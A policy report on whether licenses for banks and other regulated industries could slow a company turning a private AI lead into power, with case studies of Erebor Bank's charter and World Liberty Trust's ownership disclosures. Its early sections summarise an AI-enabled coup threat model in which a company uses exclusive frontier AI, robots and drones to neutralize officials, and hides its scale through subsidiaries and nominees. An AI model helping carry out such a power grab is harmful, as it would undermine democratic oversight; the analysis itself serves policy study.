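# Licenses as limits on power gained through AI: banking, securities, energy, defense and telecommunications

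## Why licenses might limit power gained through AI

A license, in the broad sense, is any government permission that a person or company needs before starting an activity. A bank needs a charter, a stock exchange a registration, a nuclear plant an operating license, a defense contractor a clearance for classified work, and a satellite operator an authorization to use radio frequencies. Legislators wrote most of these rules long before modern AI, to protect depositors, investors, electricity customers, military secrets and the airwaves. They matter for AI because a company that wanted to use a very strong AI model to gain money, infrastructure or military position would probably end up in one of these businesses.

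### From a private model to power

AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them. During that time, a company has a capability lead, meaning it has a stronger AI model than any that outsiders can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

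*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examines how a lead of this kind could become political power. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyber attack and strategy. One danger it describes is exclusive access to such AI. Rising costs may leave only a few companies developing the most advanced systems, and AI that can do AI research may let one of them get far ahead of the others. That company's chief executive could demand unrestricted use of the newest model, while automated researchers replace the employees who would otherwise have noticed.

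In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company automates AI development, then other office work, then physical work. It replaces its own staff, invents years' worth of technology within months, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture tiny drones, which neutralize key military and government officials. In a footnote, they describe another path, which they considered but left out of their analysis. A company with a lasting monopoly on AI grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources, perhaps without ever breaking a law.

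Davidson and colleagues doubt that existing legal checks would be enough. Complex antitrust suits often take many years, and so can new legislation. American law permits a monopoly that does not behave anticompetitively. Legislatures seldom aim laws at a single company, and the company could challenge such a law in court. Its chief executive could use subsidiaries, allies' companies and misleading accounts to hide the size of the business. The executive could also stall political action, which is often much easier to block than to start.

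In an antitrust case, the government has to act first, and the company keeps growing until the case ends. A company that needs a license has to apply for it, and the law forbids the activity until the authority approves it, so delay hurts the company instead of the government. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which regulation could require approval before certain dangerous AI developments or deployments. That would be a new license for AI itself, whereas the licenses for banks, power plants and spectrum already exist and apply to a company whatever tools it uses.

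Licenses leave a good deal uncovered. A company can generally sell access to a model, or the work the model does, without a license, and someone willing to build weapons in secret won't apply for one. However, Davidson and colleagues think that for a chief executive, secretly building up weapons right away is riskier and less plausible than first gaining broad industrial dominance. The factories, power supply and finance needed for such dominance are hard to assemble without permits.

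### What a license requirement can do

The most obvious effect of licensing is delay, because the applicant must wait while officials check its identity, finances, record and competence in a fitness review. The wait varies widely and can be short. Erebor Bank became a new national bank in eight months. A buyer can try to avoid the wait by purchasing a company that already holds the license, so many licensing laws require separate permission for the takeover, called change-of-control approval.

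License applicants also have to tell officials who owns them, where their money comes from and what they plan to do, and part of the application may become public. A false answer can be an offense in itself, which prosecutors may be able to prove even when the underlying scheme is hard to prove. But the application mostly concerns shareholders and capital. If an AI company's founder applied to buy a bank, it would not ordinarily show how strong the founder's AI model is, so officials might not learn what the founder could do with the bank. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that no rule obliged companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

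A license gives the state some leverage after approval. The state can set conditions, such as minimum capital or limits on lines of business, require regular reports, and ultimately revoke the license. This is the main difference from a one-time check, and it matters for AI because a harmless applicant may become powerful within a year or two. However, the threat of revocation weakens as others come to depend on the company. Regulators routinely close small banks, but closing the only supplier of something the military needs would hurt the government as much as the company.

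### Delay against the life of a lead

How much a licensing delay limits a company's use of an AI lead depends on how long the lead lasts. If the license takes T months, the lead lasts L months, and the company applies on the day the lead begins, it holds both the license and the lead for L − T months, or not at all if T is larger than L. With an eight-month wait and a four-month lead, the company gets the license four months after outsiders have caught up. With a twelve-month lead, it has four months to use the license while it is still ahead.

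The best public evidence on L comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once one of them reaches a given level of ability, no company can keep that level to itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the date a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it grows daily until someone releases a stronger open model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

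Other measurements fall in a similar range. On the research group Epoch AI's own index, open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, and six to seven months for cyber skills alone in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)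 puts it at up to nine months for Chinese models, which face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Against gaps of two to seven months, an eight-month wait looks long enough. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, for several reasons.

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes public. A private lead starts earlier, on the day the company can first use the model, and lasts until the company releases it or somebody else matches it. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached their scores earlier in private. But other closed-model companies are the most likely to match a private model, and their public models score close together. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models between early February and early March 2026 that scored within about a point and a half of one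 another, compared with an average gap of eight points between open and closed models. Outsiders cannot measure how far apart the unreleased models are.

A company can also apply before its lead begins. If it files six months ahead, an eight-month wait uses up only two months of the lead. A company that expects to have a strong model next year therefore has a strong reason to seek a bank charter or a power connection this year.

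Waiting for a license limits a company less if the company keeps its lead from one model to the next. Suppose a company is only three months ahead with each model but stays ahead through ten models in a row. Each lead is shorter than any likely wait for a license, but the company has the best model for years and waits only once, near the beginning.

Finally, a month of lead may come to matter much more than it does now. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A company that far ahead could extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them, and L could then exceed any wait that a licensing authority imposes.

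Governments and companies can change the lead, L, as well as the license wait, T. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes at least 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, links a long gap between internal and public models to extreme concentration of power, and recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Rules like these would make every license wait more effective by shortening the lead that the wait has to outlast.

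### Who stands behind the applicant

Disclosure and revocation work only if the authority knows who owns or controls the licensed business, but company law allows many layers between that person and the business. Control is the power to direct a company through votes, contracts or influence, and each law sets its own test for it. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the shares are in another name. A nominee is a person or company that holds shares or a license in its own name for someone else.

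Suppose that A owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 20 percent of a bank. A's economic share of the bank is 12 percent (0.60 × 0.20), but A controls 20 percent of the votes, because owning a majority of B lets A decide how B votes. B's other owners have an economic share of 8 percent in the bank but cannot change B's vote if A disagrees with them. If A instead owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of B, A's economic share falls to 7.2 percent, but A still controls 20 percent of the votes.

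Whether an authority notices A therefore depends on the test it uses. A rule covering votes above 15 percent would catch A, but one covering economic shares above 15 percent would not. A can evade both rules by using nominees. If A places the 20 percent with four friends who hold 5 percent each and vote as A instructs, the bank's register shows only four small shareholders. Nominees once hid the foreign bank BCCI's ownership of the American bank First American in much the same way. Davidson and colleagues worry about subsidiaries and allies' companies being used like this. They also expect that a leader with exclusive use of a very capable model could use it to find legal loopholes, which an examiner without such a model might not notice.

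### Whom licenses keep out

The case against relying on licenses dates back at least to *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), which argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. In Stigler's account, established companies prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would crowd in to share a subsidy. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

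He gave several examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent through its power to insure new banks. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

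In Stigler's account, industries get such favors by giving a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. The resources may be campaign contributions, party workers or help with fund-raising. He also suspected that companies rewarded legislators by hiring their law firms.

His statistics are weaker than his examples. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. He also listed limits on what an industry can get from regulation it has captured. Official procedures are slow and costly, small companies receive more than their market share would suggest, and powerful outsiders gain a say.

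For power gained through AI, the 60 percent figure supports both sides. It suggests that licensing can hold back a great many entrants, as the hopeful argument requires. But T varies between companies. An AI company with friends in government may wait a few months while its rival waits for years, and once inside, it is protected from competitors whose progress would have ended its advantage. Davidson and colleagues list lobbying for restrictions on competitors as a way to prolong a lead, and this is a form of the control over entry that Stigler described.

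Which effect wins is a matter for particular cases, and four facts about each case go a long way toward settling it:

- how long approval took;
- what the authority learned about the owners;
- what the public learned;
- whether a purchase, a partner, a nominee or political favor got the applicant round the requirement.

An applicant with no connection to AI can supply these facts just as well as an AI company can, because the license requirements are the same for both.

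## Erebor Bank: a new national bank in eight months

Erebor Bank, of Columbus, Ohio, serves technology companies, mainly in virtual currency, AI, defense and manufacturing, and the wealthy people who work for or invest in them. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, started it to win the customers that Silicon Valley Bank left behind when it failed in 2023. His backers include Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Erebor applied for its charter on June 11, 2025 and opened on February 8, 2026, 242 days later.

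### From application to opening

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, decides who may open a national bank. At least five people must apply together as an organizing group. Erebor's group consisted of directors and controlling shareholders of Erebor Group, Inc., a Delaware company that planned to merge into the bank. The bank would then have no holding company, so the organizers did not also need the Federal Reserve approval required for one.

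OCC officials judge the organizers and their business plan together. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), which rejected another applicant, lists the criteria. Organizers must know national banking law, and the managers and directors need experience with the services the bank will offer. The bank needs enough capital for its planned business, a reasonable prospect of profit, a safe way of operating and a name that does not mislead. Officials also carry out a field investigation, so they do not depend on the written application alone.

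On October 15, 2025, 126 days after the application, the OCC gave Erebor a preliminary conditional approval. The organizers could now incorporate the bank, raise its capital and build its systems, but not yet do any banking. In its approval letter, the OCC (2025) kept the right to change or withdraw its decision until final approval. The approval would expire if the organizers failed to raise the capital within 12 months or to open within 18.

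Erebor next needed deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. The FDIC approved it on December 16, day 188. When it approved another newcomer, Augustus National Bank, the FDIC named the seven factors it weighs:

- the bank's financial history and condition;
- its capital;
- its earnings prospects;
- the character and fitness of its management;
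- the risk to the insurance fund;
- the needs of the community;
- whether the bank's powers fit the purposes of the insurance law.

Several of these repeat the OCC's own tests. In American Banker's *FDIC approves Erebor Bank's deposit insurance application*, Michele Alt of the advisory firm Klaros Group said that it would be highly unusual for the FDIC to refuse after the chartering authority, here the OCC, had agreed. She assumed that the two agencies had dealt with any FDIC concerns before October.

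The FDIC did secure a source of rescue money through a capital call agreement, which gives Erebor the right to demand more capital. If the bank stops being well capitalized, the FDIC requires it to use that right to raise at least enough to become well capitalized again. Under the FDIC order, Erebor cannot change the agreement without its main federal regulator's consent.

In the last step, the OCC tests whether the bank is ready to operate. Erebor had to hire an outside auditor, adopt policies on money laundering, sanctions and credit risk, and get the OCC's consent to its information systems, including its own core processing software. At least 60 days before opening, it had to tell the OCC that it had met every requirement and ask for an examination. To open on February 8, Erebor had to send that letter by December 10, six days before the FDIC's decision, unless the OCC shortened the period.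 In its final approval, the OCC then confirms legal formalities, such as the articles of association and the paid-in capital. Erebor opened on February 8, 54 days after the FDIC approved its insurance, with $635 million in capital, according to the trade publication Banking Dive.

The 242 days do not include Erebor's preparation. An investor memo that appears to date from before the filing already listed the bank's founders, its chief risk, financial and credit officers, and its loan terms. An applicant starting from nothing would probably need longer.

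### What the OCC attached to the approval

The OCC set three conditions for the bank's first three years and can enforce them under the federal law on orders against banks. The simplest is a Tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 12 percent, meaning that the bank's core capital, mostly its owners' money, must equal at least 12 percent of its assets. The owners absorb losses up to that size before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Under the simplified rules that Erebor chose, a bank needs only 9 percent to count as well capitalized.

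A minimum leverage ratio limits a bank's growth only until its owners add capital. With the $276 million of capital in the FDIC's order, Erebor could have held about $2.3 billion in assets. With the $635 million it opened with, it could hold about $5.3 billion, and each additional $120 million allows another $1 billion in assets. The requirement has not constrained Erebor so far. EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026) gives its ratio at the end of June 2026 as 38.81 percent, against a median of 10.45 percent for American banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets.

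Erebor must give the OCC 60 days' written notice before any significant departure from its business plan, and wait for the OCC to state in writing that it does not object. Loosening its own risk limits counts as a departure, and the OCC may add new conditions when it consents. An owner therefore cannot obtain a charter for one kind of business and switch to another without the OCC's consent, at least until early 2029. How much this restrains the bank depends on how broadly its organizers wrote the plan, which outsiders may be unable to judge because part of the application is confidential.

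The third condition requires the OCC to review each candidate for director or senior executive officer and state that it has no objection before Erebor appoints them. The agency cleared eleven people by name in October, including Luckey as a director and principal shareholder. American Banker's *OCC conditionally approves Erebor's de novo charter* explains that board members normally have to live within 100 miles of the main branch. The OCC also waived this rule for six of the seven directors.

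The condition on officers was soon tested when Joshua Rosenberg, whom the OCC had cleared as chief risk officer, left before the bank opened. OCC staff accepted an interim replacement rather than delay the opening, and the comptroller, Jonathan Gould, later called the replacement well qualified. The review of officers therefore worked as a check on the substitute and delayed the bank only slightly.

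The OCC also required anyone who, together with related interests, subscribed to 10 percent or more of the first share offering to submit a biographical and financial report and wait for clearance before buying. The federal law on changes in bank control applies to purchases made after the bank opened. A 9 percent investor with no seat on the board did not have to file the OCC report, and an investor could evade the threshold by using nominees like those at First American.

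Outsiders learned much less than the OCC did. They could read the public part of the application, the approval letter and, after the bank opened, its quarterly financial data, but not the confidential exhibits. In the letter, the OCC lists its conditions in detail but explains its decision only briefly, stating that the proposal met "certain regulatory and policy requirements."

### How many applicants get through

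The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) gives yearly counts of applications and approvals for new charters. The totals for each period show how much Erebor's timing depended on a change at the agency.

| Period | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | 1,236 | 1,025 |
| 2009–2010 | 37 | 22 |
| 2011–2024 | 48 | 25 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

Applications fell from an average of 65 a year before the end of 2008 to between three and four a year after 2010, a drop of about 95 percent. The financial crisis explains part of the drop, because it made new banks less attractive to investors. Gould blames regulators, arguing that for more than a decade they signaled to potential applicants that they should not bother applying. If he is right, most of the deterrence happened before anyone filed, so the approval rate understates it.

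Approval rates for single years are rough because the OCC may decide an application the year after it arrives, but the direction since 2025 is clear enough. Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026) reports Gould's figure of 28 approvals in two years as of November 18, with several dozen applications pending. If he counts approvals the way the OCC's table does, the agency has approved seven more since early August.

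The OCC's licensing manual sets a goal of 120 days for a decision, and Erebor's took 126. Brian Graham of Klaros told Banking Dive that agencies under presidents of both parties had generally ignored the deadline, and that meeting it on an application as novel as Erebor's showed that Gould was serious. Graham had reason to welcome faster decisions, because his firm advises on financial services and his colleague Alt had lobbied the incoming administration for faster charters.

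In an August 2026 news release, the OCC (2026) claimed to have decided "many" applications within 120 days of receiving a complete file. Because the 120 days start only once the file is complete, officials who keep asking for more information can take a year without formally missing the goal. Law360's *OCC Warns Charter Hopefuls Against Incomplete Applications* reports that the OCC tightened its policy in June 2026. It will return incomplete applications without a review and start publishing its denials.

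### Wise: thirteen months and a refusal

Wise, a London payments company, applied to the OCC in the same month as Erebor to open a national trust bank in Austin, Texas. Trust banks look after customers' assets, and this one would not have had deposit insurance. Wise hoped the bank would also get an account at the Federal Reserve, so that it could settle payments directly instead of through other banks. The OCC denied the application on July 21, 2026.

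Most of the grounds concern controls against money laundering. On July 9, 2025, within a month of the filing, state regulators announced a public order against Wise's American subsidiary over failures to investigate and report suspicious activity on time, and the company agreed to pay $4.2 million. The proposed bank planned to rely on the Wise group's compliance program. The OCC concluded that it could not expect the bank to comply with the stricter rules for banks when Wise had not complied with the rules for money transmitters. It also found that the organizers did not know banking law well enough, and that the proposed managers and directors lacked experience in managing assets for customers.

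Observers disagree about how much the state order contributed to the denial. Carl Goss, a former OCC lawyer, told Banking Dive that it made a denial almost inevitable. Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner whom Seay (2026) interviewed for S&P Global, thought that the OCC would not have needed more than a year to refuse based on the order alone, and that the refusal was really a message about management. The OCC's wording slightly supports Ford's view, since the agency called such orders important but not controlling. A few weeks later the OCC also refused the Dutch company bunq, citing unresolved questions about its capital, an unrealistic business model and a chief executive who planned to work part-time and mostly from abroad.

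The contrast between Wise and Erebor is weaker evidence of favoritism than it might seem. Wise had years of compliance history for officials to examine, much of it bad, while Erebor was a new company with almost no record. A fitness review based mainly on past conduct will tend to be easier for a newcomer to pass, even if the newcomer's plans are riskier.

The refusal did make the OCC's reasoning public. Seay reports that the agencies almost always warn a weak applicant privately so that it can withdraw. He also reports that Wise's London shares fell as much as 11 percent on the day of the announcement. Under the new policy, the public may learn in detail why the OCC turned a company down, but it will still learn as little about the reasons for an approval as it did with Erebor.

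Wise kept its existing business because it holds money transmitter licenses in 48 states and moves money through partner banks. The OCC's denial kept it from a cheaper and faster way of moving money. Wise plans to apply again.

### The memo and the senator

Luckey, Thiel and Lonsdale were major Republican donors, and someone used Luckey's connections to sell shares in the bank. Axios' *New bank with tech and Trump ties clears key regulatory hurdle* (2025) noted that Business Insider had reported on a fundraising memo in August 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later obtained a copy and attached the full text to a letter she sent to Gould on April 22, 2026 (Warren, 2026).

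The memo forecasts preliminary approval in under four months, final approval about three months later, and a charter in less than six months overall, although the two stages could take nearly seven. It credits a co-founder's "unique connectivity to banking regulators," names Gould as the next comptroller, and adds that "Palmer's political network will get this done." It gives the expected filing date as "around 5/25," and the Senate did not confirm Gould until July, so the forecast seems to have been made before Erebor applied and before Gould could approve anything.

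They also planned for the bank, once approved, to use its connections with the administration to help produce guidance that would bring more money into decentralized finance (DeFi), which is lending and trading through software on public blockchains instead of through banks. In the longer term, the bank might invest its own assets in DeFi. Warren pointed out that the public section of the charter application does not mention this.

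Warren had first written to Gould in February, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She asked for the unredacted application, a list of meetings, and any messages between the OCC and the White House or Erebor. She also wanted proof that Adam Cohen had recused himself from the case. Cohen had submitted Erebor's application as a partner at the law firm Skadden, and the OCC named him its chief counsel on July 30, 2025, 49 days after the filing. In April Warren asked again, for either the recusal or an ethics waiver. She also asked about Jacob Hirshman, an Erebor co-founder and former executive at the crypto company Circle, which she described as one of Gould's former clients.

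Gould answered the February letter on March 12. In the passages that Warren quotes, he declined to comment on "media allegations" about the memo. He wrote that he had worked in financial services for 25 years and complied with ethics law in any relationships with people who had business before the OCC, and that the agency regularly met applicants and dealt with officials across the executive branch. In those passages, he neither confirmed nor denied that he knew Hirshman or that the White House had raised the application. At a Senate hearing in February about another applicant, World Liberty, Gould told Warren that the only political pressure he had felt from the government came from her, Banking Dive reported.

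Erebor also refused to hand over the memo, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Deepens Probe of Seemingly Corrupt Approval of Bank Charter*. Warren asked Erebor and the OCC to answer her April questions by May 6. Neither appears to have published a reply.

Warren argues that Erebor either expected the charter as a political favor or misled its investors. But the promoters may have sincerely believed in their influence while the OCC, under a comptroller who wanted more new banks, would have approved them just as quickly without it. The accuracy of their "under four months" forecast does not settle the question, because the OCC's 120-day goal would predict the same timing. The documents Warren requested could help. Records of Cohen's recusal would show whether the applicant's former lawyer had any part in the decision, and each applicant's waiting time would show whether unconnected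 companies moved as fast as Erebor.

Influence might also have worked through general policy rather than special treatment for one application. Donors who want bank charters can help elect an administration that makes them easier for everybody to get. An inquiry into how the OCC handled one application would find nothing improper in that. Stigler expected established companies to use their resources to keep newcomers out, but here the newcomers had the resources and the rules moved in their favor.

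### Erebor since it opened

Erebor's deposits grew from $1.1 billion in late March to $4.05 billion in early July, after it added nearly 400 customers in three months, according to The Next Web's *Palmer Luckey's Erebor bank eyes an $8bn valuation as deposits quadruple* (2026). Luckey said none of that quarter's growth came from his own companies. Stenlund's *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that deposits had passed $7 billion and loans had reached $1.2 billion by November. Over the summer Erebor raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, four times the $2 billion in the memo.

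Erebor's lending is still small. Management puts loans at about 12 percent of deposits, while Stenlund's totals imply up to 17 percent, possibly because borrowers have not drawn all the credit Erebor approved. Borrowers include the chip company Positron and the nuclear developer Valar Atomics. The memo had also proposed lending against the specialized chips in AI data centers, for up to 90 percent of their value, at interest rates of 10 to 20 percent. It promised a profit by the sixth month of operation, but Erebor lost $10.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, which included that month. Management now expects the bank to be profitable by the end of the year.

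One of Erebor's early products converted stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar, into cash for free. The bank withdrew the offer after trading firms found a way to exploit it, The Information reports in *How Erebor Bank's Sweet Stablecoin Deal Backfired*.

Erebor has signed a preliminary deal to handle dollar payments for Banco de Venezuela, while Venezuela is still under US sanctions. The Information's *Luckey's Erebor Bank Plots Syria Expansion* describes the bank as a vital new financial link between the United States and Venezuela, and reports that it has told staff and some investors it could help Syria too. The charter application mentioned foreign bank clients, so the Venezuelan business may have been part of the approved plan. Outsiders cannot tell whether Erebor needed the OCC's consent for it.

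Warren will probably become chair of the Banking Committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Stenlund expects them to examine the speed of the approval. As chair, she could call hearings and seek subpoenas, which she could not do on her own when Gould declined to comment. She wrote in February, when Erebor had been open for less than three weeks, that the charter would have to be terminated if it turned out to be a corrupt favor. Ending it now would mean moving more than $7 billion of deposits and finding another bank for the Venezuelan payments.

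## World Liberty Trust: what a bank application reveals about its owners

World Liberty Financial is the crypto company behind the stablecoin USD1. Banking Dive reports that Zach Witkoff founded it with President Trump's three sons. Witkoff's father, Steve, is Trump's special envoy to the Middle East. On January 5, 2026, Zach Witkoff and four others applied to the OCC to open a national bank, World Liberty Trust Company, which would issue USD1 and manage the money backing it. The OCC gave preliminary conditional approval on August 14, after 221 days, compared with 126 for Erebor.

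The bank would not lend or take insured deposits, so it did not need the FDIC's approval. According to The Pulse of NH's *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status in unprecedented move* (2026), an ABC News report, no company belonging to a sitting president's family had ever been granted bank status before. Senators, journalists and campaign groups tried to find out who owned the bank, so the case is a good test of how much an application reveals.

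### What owners and managers must file

Applicants for any new national bank fill in the same form. The organizers, proposed directors and senior executive officers must each submit an Interagency Biographical and Financial Report and a fingerprint card, which officials use to check for a criminal record. So must anyone who will own or control 10 percent or more of the stock, alone or in concert with others.

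The biographical half of the report covers identity, citizenship, education, past jobs and business affiliations. It also covers legal history, including criminal charges, bankruptcies and actions by regulators. The financial half lists income, assets, debts and guarantees, so officials can compare a person's wealth with the amount they propose to invest.

Applicants must also list every known buyer of the shares. They must state how much each insider and 10 percent holder will invest, how much of that is borrowed, directly or indirectly, and how the borrower will repay it. A nominee who buys shares with a loan from the true owner would have to disclose the loan or lie about it.

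The organizers sign a certificate that the application is true, correct and complete. Under the certificate's terms, they can lose the charter and face criminal prosecution for misrepresenting or omitting a material fact.

### What the public could read

The public volume of World Liberty Trust Company's *Interagency Charter and Federal Deposit Insurance Application* (2026) is about twenty pages long, and many of its answers only refer to confidential exhibits.

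| Applicants must provide | What the public volume contains |
|---|---|
| Owners of 10 percent or more | One name, WLTC Holdings LLC, as sole shareholder; the ownership chart is confidential |
| Reports on directors and senior officers | Short careers of the five directors and the names of three other officers; the reports are confidential |
| Investments and loans behind the shares | A statement that WLTC Holdings will receive all the shares |
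| Conflicts of interest | A statement that the organizers know of none |
| Business plan | A few sentences; the plan is confidential |

WLTC Holdings is a limited liability company in Miami. Banking law requires each of the five directors to own a qualifying interest in it, but the public volume of the application identifies none of its other owners. It also doesn't show whether anyone outside management filed a biographical report as a 10 percent holder. The company lists nine confidential exhibits containing such reports but names only eight directors and officers. The ninth exhibit may be about the chief financial officer, whom the company had not yet identified, or someone else.

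The public volume shows how close the bank would be to the rest of the business. It would share an office building with World Liberty Financial, Inc. and SC Financial Technologies, LLC, both of which the organizers call its affiliates. The proposed chief trust officer and chief compliance officer gave SC Financial Technologies as their address. Zach Witkoff would be both president and chairman. The other four directors are Robert Witkoff; Scott Alper, president of the Witkoff Group; and two independent directors.

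The organizers' response to the question about conflicts of interest looks odd because the bank's regulator answers to the president, whose children are among the bank's backers. They may have read the question narrowly, since they went on to promise to obey the OCC's rule on conflicts between a trust bank and its customers.

There are good reasons to keep some of the file confidential, since biographical reports contain private financial details and a business plan would help competitors. Those reasons apply less to an ownership chart, and the OCC has published ownership chains before. In its approval letter for Crypto.com's trust bank, the OCC traced ownership from a Delaware company through a Maltese one to a parent in the Cayman Islands.

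The public had 30 days after notice of the application to comment. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2026), which represents more than 700 community organizations, objected that the bank's scope and relationships were unclear because most of the application referred to confidential attachments.

The application matters more now that the government collects less ownership information elsewhere. On August 11, three days before the approval, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau made permanent a rule exempting American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. It also announced that it would delete the information it held on US persons (Schleifer 2026, *Implications of the National Trust Bank Charter for World Liberty Trust Co*). For many American companies, a license application may now be the only time federal officials ask for a list of owners.

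### The Emirati stake

On January 31, 26 days after the filing, The Wall Street Journal reported that Aryam Investment 1, a company with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had bought 49 percent of World Liberty for about half a billion dollars. Warren set out the findings in a February 26 letter to Gould, including that two of Tahnoon's executives sat on World Liberty's five-person board. The sellers were the Trump and Witkoff families, according to a U.S. Senate letter of February 24.

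World Liberty's website lists a 38 percent stake for an entity affiliated with Trump and members of his family, according to Fox Business' *Trump-linked World Liberty crypto venture gets preliminary approval from currency comptroller*. If both figures are right, two groups own 87 percent of the company. Neither figure appears in the public volume of the bank's application.

Democrats in Congress then tried to get the names from the regulator. On January 13, before the Journal's report, Warren had asked Gould to delay the review until the president sold his interest. American Banker's *OCC won't delay World Liberty Financial charter review* reports that Gould refused. At a hearing in February, she asked whether World Liberty had disclosed the Emirati company as a principal shareholder of the proposed bank. Gould declined to discuss details of the application, according to Banking Dive. In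 the letter of February 24, a group of senators asked who the ultimate beneficial owners were and complained that the ownership chart and the list of investors in WLTC Holdings were confidential. Representative Gregory Meeks wrote to the Treasury that members of a House committee had asked similar questions and received no direct answers.

Particle News reports that Gould was open to letting senior leaders of the Banking Committee read the unredacted application in confidence. World Liberty maintained that it had complied with the disclosure rules. That could be true, because a company can tell the OCC everything the form requires while the public learns almost nothing. A confidential reading would have let a few senators check the company's answer but would not have informed anyone else.

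Another critic, the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (AFREF, 2026), argued that foreign control of the bank would require the Federal Reserve's approval and a national security review of foreign investment. The OCC went ahead without the approval or the review.

### What the OCC disclosed in its approval

The OCC published more about the bank's owners in its approval letter, Corporate Decision 1385, than the applicants did in their public volume. In the passages Schleifer describes, the agency identifies DT Marks SC LLC, whose president is Eric Trump, as a passive indirect investor in the bank. It also says the bank and World Liberty Financial LLC share indirect owners, but does not name them.

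The OCC's answer about foreign investors depends on the difference between two companies with almost the same name. The agency wrote that World Liberty Financial, Inc. was not a party to the application and that its investors "would not have an investment in, or control over, the Bank." Schleifer points out that the Inc. and the LLC are separate companies and accepts that the OCC's statement is technically accurate, but he notes that the Trump family has invested in both the bank and the Inc.

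If the OCC is right, an Emirati stake in the Inc. gives its holder no shares in the bank, but the holder could still benefit from the bank's income. USD1 holders ordinarily receive no interest, while the dollars and Treasury funds behind the coin earn it. At an assumed rate of 4 percent, $4 billion of reserves would earn $160 million a year. The bank could pay much of that to its affiliates for technology, marketing or use of the brand, and the affiliates' owners would benefit without owning any part of the bank. Whether it does so depends on contracts that the public cannot see, so a list of shareholders would not fully show who profits from the bank.

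The OCC also rejected the argument that it should refuse the application because it could not judge the president's family impartially. It wrote that career staff had reviewed the application against the usual legal and policy requirements, and that Gould and his staff had acted consistently with their ethical obligations. The White House told ABC News that there was no conflict because the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage. ABC News pointed out that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee.

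The OCC's reply addresses how officials handled the application. AFREF's managing director, Patrick Woodall, raised a more basic objection, telling Banking Dive that the insurmountable conflicts started with the OCC's "inability to reject" it. An honest review by career staff would not remove that problem if nobody at the agency felt free to refuse. The applicants waited 95 days longer than Erebor, which suggests that the family's connections did not speed up the decision, at least by that comparison, but the outcome could still have been certain from the start.

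### Passivity commitments and how to check them

The OCC's main protection against hidden influence was a set of passivity commitments, signed promises by investors not to influence the licensed company. Three indirect investors in WLTC Holdings gave them. Scribner (2026), in *The Trump family's crypto empire is getting a bank*, reports that Eric Trump signed the one for DT Marks SC LLC. According to Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint*, the investors promise not to:

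- seek seats on the board or propose directors;
- solicit proxies, meaning other shareholders' authority to vote for them;
- try to influence management's decisions;
- use material nonpublic information.

An investor with more than 9.9 percent must also give management the right to vote the excess. That limit is just below the 10 percent at which bank regulators commonly start to ask whether a shareholder has control.

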